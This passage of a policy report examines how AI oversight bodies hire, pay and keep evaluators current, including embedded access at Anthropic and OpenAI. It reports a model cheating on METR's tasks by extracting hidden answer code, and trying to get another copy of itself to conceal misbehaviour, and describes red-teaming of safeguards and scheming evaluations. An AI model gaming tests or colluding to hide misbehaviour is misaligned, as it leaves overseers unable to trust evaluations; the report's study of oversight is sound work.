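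None of this shows how quickly expertise becomes obsolete. If an organization's tests each lasted 19 months, like the cyber test above, and it replaced them at a steady pace, it would replace nearly two-thirds of them every year. A much smaller share of its staff's knowledge would become obsolete, because someone who has written a good test can use many of the same skills to write a harder one. The assumed rate of 50 percent may therefore be too low for tests and too high for an evaluator's knowledge as a whole.

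### Skills that outlast a model

Experimental design is probably the best example of a lasting skill in AI oversight. In March 2026 METR reported that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lowered recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A good statistician could have spotted that problem in 1990. Testers also need this skill to notice when a model appears to improve only because they gave it more tokens. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on computer networks, 40 times the limit in its shorter tests, and thinks they would probably do still better with more.

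AI systems are not yet good at this part of the job. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its employees judged none of the evaluations useful. This result has the same weakness as weapons designers' testimony about tacit knowledge, since the judges were experts assessing a possible substitute for themselves. METR could address this by mixing in evaluations designed by people and hiding who wrote each one. The result may also soon be out of date, because it describes the models of November 2026.

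Much security knowledge also lasts. AISI's cyber tasks include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), which security specialists were doing long before language models existed. The habit of asking what an attacker would try next remains useful even after companies fix individual weaknesses in their software.

Incident investigation changes slowly too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions that METR has looked into several hacking incidents involving AI agents. An investigator has to secure the records before someone overwrites them, establish the order of events, and check people's explanations against the evidence. GAO's auditors did much of this when they compared the dates in NNSA's plans for Fogbank with what happened, and they didn't need to know how to make the material.

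Good tools can also outlast the tests they run. AISI built a toolkit called Inspect for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began publishing more of the software behind its tests. When a test becomes too easy, staff can write new tasks without rebuilding the system that runs and scores them. A nuclear regulator does something similar when it keeps a safety code and changes the reactor data.

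These skills still need current knowledge to be useful. An excellent experimenter who last worked with an AI model two years ago might design a careful test of abilities that every model now has. An AI oversight body could pair experienced investigators and statisticians with people who use the latest models every day. This would slow the loss of expertise, since only part of the staff would need constant retraining.

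### Nuclear knowledge moves too

Nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories also face some changes in technology. The NRC now has to review advanced reactors that differ a good deal from those it licensed before. Computing has changed even more since wartime Los Alamos did some of its calculations by hand.

However, old reactors stay in service when new types arrive, so the regulator needs the old knowledge as well as the new. In the formula, this raises the amount of expertise needed without raising the obsolescence rate much. Suppose that in one year a nuclear regulator loses 2 percent of its knowledge to obsolescence and has to expand its expertise by 10 percent to cover new designs. It must then add 24 units instead of 14. That is a lot, but less than half the 56 units an organization must add to stay level when half its knowledge goes out of date.

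AI oversight bodies may also need some of their old knowledge for longer than people expect. Anyone who downloads a model with public files can keep running it for years, and an investigator might have to reconstruct how a model behaved long after the company withdrew it. Knowledge of how to make Fogbank seemed obsolete in the early 1990s, but NNSA needed it again within ten years. An AI oversight body can't hold long interviews about every old model, but it could keep its test results, with notes on how staff obtained them, at little cost.

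Another difference is that an AI model can change quickly while evaluators are examining it, whereas the warheads that the laboratories assess change slowly. After AISI had tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model. That version was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

Fast change gives AI evaluators frequent practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or more than one a month. An evaluator can predict what a new model will do, see the result within weeks, and try again with the next one. American weapons designers lost that kind of practice in 1992, and a reactor reviewer may wait many years to learn whether a judgment was right. An AI evaluator might become competent much sooner than a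 nuclear specialist, though AISI's count shows only that there have been many chances to learn.

### Government laboratories and private companies

Governments built much of the original nuclear expertise themselves. The US government paid for the first bombs and naval reactors, and it still owns the weapons laboratories. When a laboratory loses a designer, an experienced colleague can train the successor. Reactor companies know their own designs better than the NRC does, but the NRC can refuse a license until they answer its questions.

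The companies that build frontier AI know the most about it. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It saw test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost nobody outside the company had seen such data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

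Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and that employees who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People often misjudge their own productivity, so that figure may be much too high. But an overseer who tests only released models is studying older systems than the ones the company's own researchers use.

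METR estimated that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version of the report, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, so other overseers can't learn it by reading the report. The missing evidence is explicit knowledge, but the redactions leave it with the few people who took part in the investigation, as if it were tacit. It will also go out of date. If the length of tasks Anthropic's models could complete doubled every four months, it would have grown by more than half during the 11-week investigation.

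Companies can choose to share more. OpenAI publishes measurements of how its researchers use AI, and it argues that the law should require every leading AI company to report such indicators. This helps outsiders keep up, but for now OpenAI decides what to measure and when to publish it. A nuclear regulator would be in a weak position if it had to learn about reactors mainly from the reports companies chose to release.

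The UK government is trying to reduce this dependence by building its own scientific capability, so that officials can understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact." AISI will still need to hire people who could earn more at the companies, and to get access to models before their public release. A weapons laboratory can bring back a retired designer to teach recruits, but AISI was founded in 2023 and has almost no retirees to call on. For now, many of the people who could teach its staff about the newest systems work for the companies the staff are supposed to check.

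## Hiring and keeping AI specialists in public bodies

AI oversight bodies have to compete for staff with the companies they examine, and Britain has recruited on the largest scale. The European Union took about two years to bring its AI Office to the planned staffing level, and the American testing center had no permanent head for much of 2026.

### Who works there in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year to spend, according to its *About* page. It doesn't appear to publish an attrition rate, so the best public evidence on turnover is the changing list of its leaders. Its *AISI Team* page named six leaders in March 2025. By late November 2026, three had given up their leadership posts and a fourth had moved to a smaller role.

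Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the AI Security Institute on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute's *Careers* page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Four changes among six people in 20 months is a lot, but it is weak evidence of how long ordinary researchers stay.

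Vacancies are also hard to count. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, but at least four, including one for a research director, only invited expressions of interest. By late November it was advertising almost no jobs, which could mean it had filled its posts or paused hiring.

The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would open with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About a year later it had just over 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave a figure above 140 in a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

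Only some of these people oversee frontier models. Virkkunen counted over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a lower number just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2. The gap may reflect departures or a different way of counting. The AI safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people were joining the office, a figure that may refer to the roughly 40 contract posts the Commission hopes to fill in 2027.

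The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. He may be a good choice for a unit that has to get things done inside the Commission, but he will depend on his staff for technical judgment.

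Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111.

The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the least money and the least stable leadership. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, and mentions departures but doesn't say how many. CAISSI doesn't seem to publish a headcount. If it spent its whole budget on people who cost $250,000 each, including overheads, it could employ 40.

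In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported.

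### How AISI pays above the civil service scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary as part of regular pay. In a 2025 advertisement, the maximum salary for a *Research Scientist* was £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base pay and £76,230 in allowance. The table compares that advertisement with AISI's 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

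| Level | Base pay, 2025 | Base pay, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 | Total salary, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |

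Base pay rose by 4 percent at every level, but AISI cut the allowance by the same number of pounds, so employees who stayed at the same point on the scale got no raise. Their pensions did grow slightly, because AISI contributes 28.97 percent of base pay. At Level 7 the contribution is about £20,700, or 14 percent of total salary. This is about half of ONR's rate, so the pension helps AISI less than the 28.97 percent figure suggests.

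Few recruits will earn £145,000. In its 2026 advertisement for researchers who study whether models can detect and game tests, AISI expected to hire at Level 4, or perhaps Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Level 7 is a single figure rather than a range, so someone who reaches it can't get another raise on this scale.

The method is inexpensive relative to AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff earned £95,000 on average, raising their salaries by half would cost £4.75 million a year before employment taxes, about 7 percent of the budget. The greater difficulty is probably fairness within government. At Level 7 the allowance more than doubles base pay, so a colleague with the same base salary but no allowance earns less than half as much. NRC officials gave a similar reason for not using most of the pay and hiring powers in the ADVANCE Act.

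AISI also needed to hire faster than the civil service normally does. Its candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission can make exceptions when the service needs them. After AISI approached it in 2024, the commission tested "Class Approvals," which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without requesting approval for each one. AISI had to give these candidates technical and behavioral interviews and report how it used the approvals.

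The main drawback of this arrangement is weaker protection against favoritism, because other qualified people may never hear about the job. The commission publishes only the exceptions it approves for senior posts (Pay Band 2 and above), so exceptions for most researchers probably go unpublished. The commission was satisfied enough with the trial to expand it and offer the method to other organizations. But its account doesn't include how many people were hired or how long they stayed, so it is evidence that AISI can hire quickly but not that it can keep people.

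### Salary and equity

AI companies usually offer equity as well as a salary, and public bodies can match only the salary by raising pay. In a hypothetical case, an AISI researcher earns £95,000, and a company offers her £200,000 plus £400,000 in shares, which she would receive in equal parts over four years. If AISI doubled her pay, it would nearly match the salary, but she would still give up £100,000 a year in shares by staying.

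The shares could end up worth far more than £400,000, or nothing. They also make it expensive for her to come back, because if she left the company after one year, she would give up shares worth £300,000 at their original price. A public body may therefore do better to approach people who have already received most of their shares and can afford a pay cut. But a recruit who keeps her shares has a stake in a company she may have to investigate. The body must then ask her to sell them, which may be difficult if the company is private, or keep her off some of its most important cases.

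### Fixed terms and secondments

The EU's new recruits will be contract agents, whom the European Commission (2026) uses in specialized fields where it has too few permanent officials. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) lists an initial contract of one year, which can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official languages and register for a general selection test. They had to apply by September 2026 for jobs that may open at any time in 2027, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the hiring if the budget falls short. AISI has a much larger pool of candidates because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles.

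A fixed term has some advantages for an employer in a fast-changing field. The employer can hire a specialist without knowing whether it will need her specialty in six years, and can later replace her with someone whose skills are more current. A researcher who would never join the civil service for life might agree to two years.

Critics of the IAEA's seven-year limit worry that people who will soon need a job may avoid offending a future employer. Fixed-term contracts for AI specialists carry the same risk. A specialist whose contract is running out will probably look for work at an AI company, possibly one she is investigating. A ban on joining such companies for a year or two would reduce the conflict of interest, but fewer people would take the job unless the public body paid them while they waited.

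The six-year limit also means that even if a unit hired at a steady rate and everyone stayed as long as possible, about 17 percent would leave each year, well above the NRC's attrition in fiscal 2025. The Commission isn't hiring at a steady rate. Forty people who start in 2027 will all reach their limit in 2033 unless they find permanent posts first, so the AI Office is setting itself up for a group of departures similar to a small retirement wave, although the people leaving may be in their thirties.

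Secondments avoid the equity problem because the specialist keeps her old job. AISI's 2026 advertisement lists secondment as one way of joining but doesn't name the employers that lend people. An engineer on loan from an AI company could teach colleagues how such companies train their models. But she couldn't fairly examine her own employer, and its rivals would object if she saw their unreleased systems. With so few frontier companies, those two restrictions rule out much of the work. She would be more useful building tools or teaching. Universities could supply people with fewer conflicts of interest.

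Britain has already had a dispute about mixed loyalties. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest." She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions. Clifford wasn't on secondment, but the same question would apply throughout a secondment, because a secondee still has an outside employer.

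### Institutes outside the civil service

A government can also pay an outside institute to employ specialists at salaries outside the civil service scale, as the United States does at its weapons laboratories. A recent hire by the nonprofit METR suggests that an independent body could recruit well in AI. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*. This is only one case, and the article doesn't mention what METR pays.

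Such an institute would still depend on the government for access. AP points out that AI companies can limit what independent evaluation firms see and can stop using them. The AI Office now has the legal power to require access to models, so an institute working on its behalf would be in a stronger position than one a company had invited.

The nuclear example shows the main drawback of moving evaluators to an institute. The weapons contractors have been able to recruit, but NNSA has struggled to keep enough federal staff to check their work. If the AI Office made such a move, it would still need some staff of its own who could tell a careful evaluation from a poor one. It would need fewer of them, but would have to hire them on the same salaries that prompted the move.

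### Charging the developers

Regulators in other industries often charge the companies they oversee, and AI bodies could do the same. The case for fees is strongest where the ordinary budget is small or uncertain. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the American center needs nearly $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If six developers split that cost equally, each would pay about $17 million, and the money would not have to come from another public program.

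Fees can make a regulator reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, especially when there are so few. Congress or Parliament could reduce this danger by fixing the formula in law, so that no company could bargain over its bill or stop paying after a bad report. A flat fee would burden a small developer more than a large one, which is a reason to charge by revenue or computing use.

Fee funding doesn't guarantee a regulator a stable staff. Both the NRC and ONR charge their industries for most of their work, but the NRC recently lost staff about twice as fast as ONR, and a government-wide hiring freeze kept it from replacing most of those who left. An AI body would therefore need both fee income and the legal freedom to spend it on staff.

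### What attracts people besides pay

Irving took his first government job at AISI after leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives as one reason that coordination is important and has too few resources. Engels said he moved to METR because he was worried about what superintelligent AI could do. Both statements seem sincere, but they come from people who accepted a public-interest job. People who considered one and chose a company instead seldom publish their reasons.

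AISI also offers researchers early access to models from several companies, a great deal of computing power, and freedom to publish without pressure to ship a product. A company researcher normally works with only her own employer's unreleased models. The American center gave up one of these attractions when it stopped publishing its research in 2026. AP also reports that officials there have been asked to report informally to the White House, which worries critics who want its findings to be independent. A researcher who joined to give the public honest test results might well leave over this even if she were well paid.

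Ordinary bureaucracy can drive people away too. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* cites an expert named Wallich, who says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff in Britain and that security clearance rules can keep experts who haven't lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI says the usual clearance requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. AISI can therefore hire a leading researcher from abroad in a few weeks but then have to leave her out of some of its most important meetings for two years, which is most of her time there if she stays only three.

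None of the three bodies appears to publish an exit survey. The NRC's surveys show why one would be useful, since departing staff listed stress and limits on telework as well as pay. With an exit survey, AISI could cheaply find out whether its researchers leave for money, because of promotion rules, or because they think they can do more good elsewhere. It could then judge whether a larger allowance would have kept them.

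### New knowledge and old cases

Some turnover is good for an AI oversight body. A researcher who left an AI company last month knows how it trains and tests models today, including much that it doesn't publish. This knowledge soon goes out of date, so a body that kept the same researchers for 20 years could be stable but badly informed. Staff who leave for AI companies may also take a habit of careful testing with them.

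This works only if the body can replace people quickly, since a vacant post brings in no current knowledge, and if the replacements come from the frontier. AISI may be able to meet both conditions. The AI Office would find it harder. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that recruitment there is slow, largely because its rigid salaries compete poorly with private ones.

Turnover harms investigations more than it harms model testing. Suppose four people spend 18 months investigating a company, and each has a 30 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all four will still be there at the end is only about 12 percent. At ONR's turnover of about 6 percent a year, it would be 69 percent. In both cases, at least one of the four will almost certainly remain. The investigation can therefore continue despite rapid turnover if everyone knows the whole case, but not if each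 person knows only one part.

Some of what investigators know stays useful long after a particular AI model is replaced. They remember what a company promised after an earlier incident, which of its answers later proved wrong, and whom to ask when a document is missing. A company with long-serving lawyers can take advantage of an investigator who has yet to learn all this. Case files help, but a newcomer who doesn't know that a company changed its story may not think to compare this year's answer with one from three years ago.

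A public body could therefore let technical specialists come and go while trying harder to keep the people who run its cases. The AI Office has defined suitable posts for "operations specialists", who will track each supervised company and point out inconsistencies and missed deadlines. But the Commission is offering them the same contracts as the technology specialists, so they too must leave after six years unless they find another post.

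## Keeping AI evaluators' knowledge current

A specialist who joins an AI oversight body from an AI company brings knowledge that soon goes out of date, and she can't renew it just by reading what companies publish. She needs early access to new models, information about how companies trained them, enough computing power for her own tests, and time for her own research.

Suppose a new model refuses to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who has only the public version can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard is stopping it. A version without the safeguard would help her find out. If that version does very well on her test, she needs to know whether the company trained it on similar problems, because that training could make the score overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

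Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous.

Computing power gives evaluators some independence from the companies. AISI has priority access to a British public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion, which it can use to study open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If every company shut an evaluator out, it could still practice on models with fairly recent capabilities, at least in cybersecurity.

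Evaluators who do research learn to question the tests themselves. In July 2025 AISI criticized "scheming evaluations," which test whether a model will secretly misbehave. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. AISI compared them with 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by chimpanzees that seemed to use sign language, read too much into what they saw. Defenders of the tests answer that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they don't show what it will usually do. An evaluator who only ran other people's tests would be less likely to notice that difference.

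### From first access to published finding

OpenAI has described how AISI examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policies and versions of the models with some protections removed. AISI's researchers could also use the company's monitoring models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers looked for ways around the safeguards, met OpenAI's staff every week, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its policies, retraining models and fixing software.

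The evaluators probably learned more from weekly meetings than they would have from a single delivery of documents, because they could ask why a fix had worked and then try to break it. But this account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the work as a success.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 went less smoothly. METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. It then ran its usual software tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon.

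The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
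| Left out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its judgment was only partly independent of the company.

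OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on such information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

The evaluators learned more about how models cheat, which they could use in future evaluations. OpenAI also told them about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR expects the problem to get harder if future models seem better behaved, because those models may only have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think outsiders can rule this out by testing a model before release; they would need access to the company's internal systems.

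### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access." Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." But as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

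Anthropic announced terms for METR ten days later. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their examiners.

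OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo Research will study whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will examine the company's own safety tests. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

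| Evaluator | What it sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, training data and unfinished models, within an agreed scope | Its conclusions, though OpenAI can redact the evidence |
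| Transluce at OpenAI | Safety tests, their results and selected models | Nothing about results from models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's project will last six weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it was unfavorable. But none of the four projects is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

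The limits on conversation may do the most to keep evaluators from learning. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots." An evaluator can request a document only if she suspects it exists, but an engineer at the next desk might mention a problem she had never considered. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

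METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research, which was separate from the September pledge, shows how much evaluators can learn from close contact. METR interviewed about 15 people and met often with the two Anthropic employees who, in its view, knew the most about measuring the company's acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its understanding of what might slow progress "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, so an outsider with only the first batch of data might have reached a wrong conclusion.

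Little of that understanding could be passed on, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to publication, but it doesn't apply to sharing the full report confidentially with a few government evaluators. Weapons laboratories handle a similar problem by having people with security clearances review each other's classified work.

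Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks but make it harder to compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information, so its staff could see what was normal across the industry. The security concern is fair, however. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

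Business ties are another weakness. Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing a company's favor would harm it less.

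In December 2026 both programs were still voluntary. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluators would then have no way to keep their knowledge current.

### Access backed by law

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to some of the access that companies now grant voluntarily. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) when a company's documents don't show whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

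The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, so it can't freely publish what it learns. The more serious limit is that the power is meant for investigations rather than for training evaluators. An evaluator who receives a million lines of source code once, in the middle of a dispute, may not know where to look. The EU's voluntary code of practice could provide more regular contact, because it calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", and they propose a common way of describing levels of access.

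The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators still have to negotiate with much more powerful companies without uniform rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has cited its four pilot projects as support for its commitments under the accord. For OpenAI, then, the accord has so far led to arrangements whose limits the company negotiated itself.

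Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed according to The Decoder, also provides for outside auditors. A company can't cancel an audit that the law requires, though it may have some influence over the auditor if it chooses and pays the firm. Auditors also tend to learn different things than evaluators do. Someone who checks whether a company followed its safety plan can learn a great deal about its procedures without testing a model. How much anyone else learns would depend on what the auditor can tell the public and whether a state agency can see the rest.

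In June 2026 Amodei called for a stronger system, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models. He compared it to aircraft inspection. A law requiring this would stop companies from withdrawing testers' access, but the agency would need enough current expertise to recognize when a tester had missed something.

### Help from AI tools

A small team might keep up with more models if AI systems did part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested whether AI agents could correct known faults in other models. They built the agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them one fault at a time to correct, such as deception, flattery or compliance with users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The agents repeatedly changed how they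 trained the faulty model, using safety test scores to guide the changes.

Across ten faults, the methods the agents found significantly reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The improvement also appeared on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it less likely that the agents merely learned to raise one score.

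The researchers chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They say nobody has a good way to score work on harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. An oversight body often does its most valuable work before a test exists, when an evaluator notices a fault that nobody has named. AI models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, so for now they seem more useful for repeating known checks than for deciding what to check.

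Even routine checks need some human review. Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 records of a model's behavior and clears 9,500, and staff find nothing wrong in a random sample of 300 cleared records. They can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the cleared records contain misbehavior they would recognize, but almost 95 records still could. Staff could also plant records with known faults to measure how well the tool catches familiar problems, though not new ones.

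The best tools often come from the companies under review. METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. A company could stop supplying a tool after a critical report. A model might also overlook faults in a closely related one because both were trained on similar data, or might help conceal them. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using a rival company's model for a second opinion and keeping an open-weight model on their own computers. No company can cut off access to that open-weight model, though it may be some months behind.

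People may also lose skills that they hand over to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many worried about losing deeper skills, including the ability to criticize code. Employees also often asked Claude questions instead of asking colleagues, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring. These are workers' own impressions, and nobody measured whether their skills had declined. But an oversight body should take the warning seriously, because its staff need to be able to criticize a result more than they need to produce one quickly.

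The body could have each evaluator do a few tests a year without AI, then compare the findings with those of colleagues who used it. This would show what the tools missed and whether evaluators could still work without them. These tests would take time, and a team may be unwilling to do them if it adopted AI because it was short of people.

### Slowing the frontier

Evaluators would have less to relearn if frontier AI advanced more slowly. In his September essay, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

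The invented formula gives a rough estimate of how much a slowdown in AI progress might help. With 12 percent attrition and half its knowledge going out of date each year, an organization must add 56 units of expertise a year for every 100 to stay level. If progress slowed so that the same loss took two years, the annual obsolescence rate would fall to about 29 percent (1 − √0.5), and the organization would need to add 38 units, about a third less. But it would still have to use the extra time to hire and teach people. If it added only 14 units a year, its expertise would fall and eventually settle at 37 units, instead of 25 at the faster pace.

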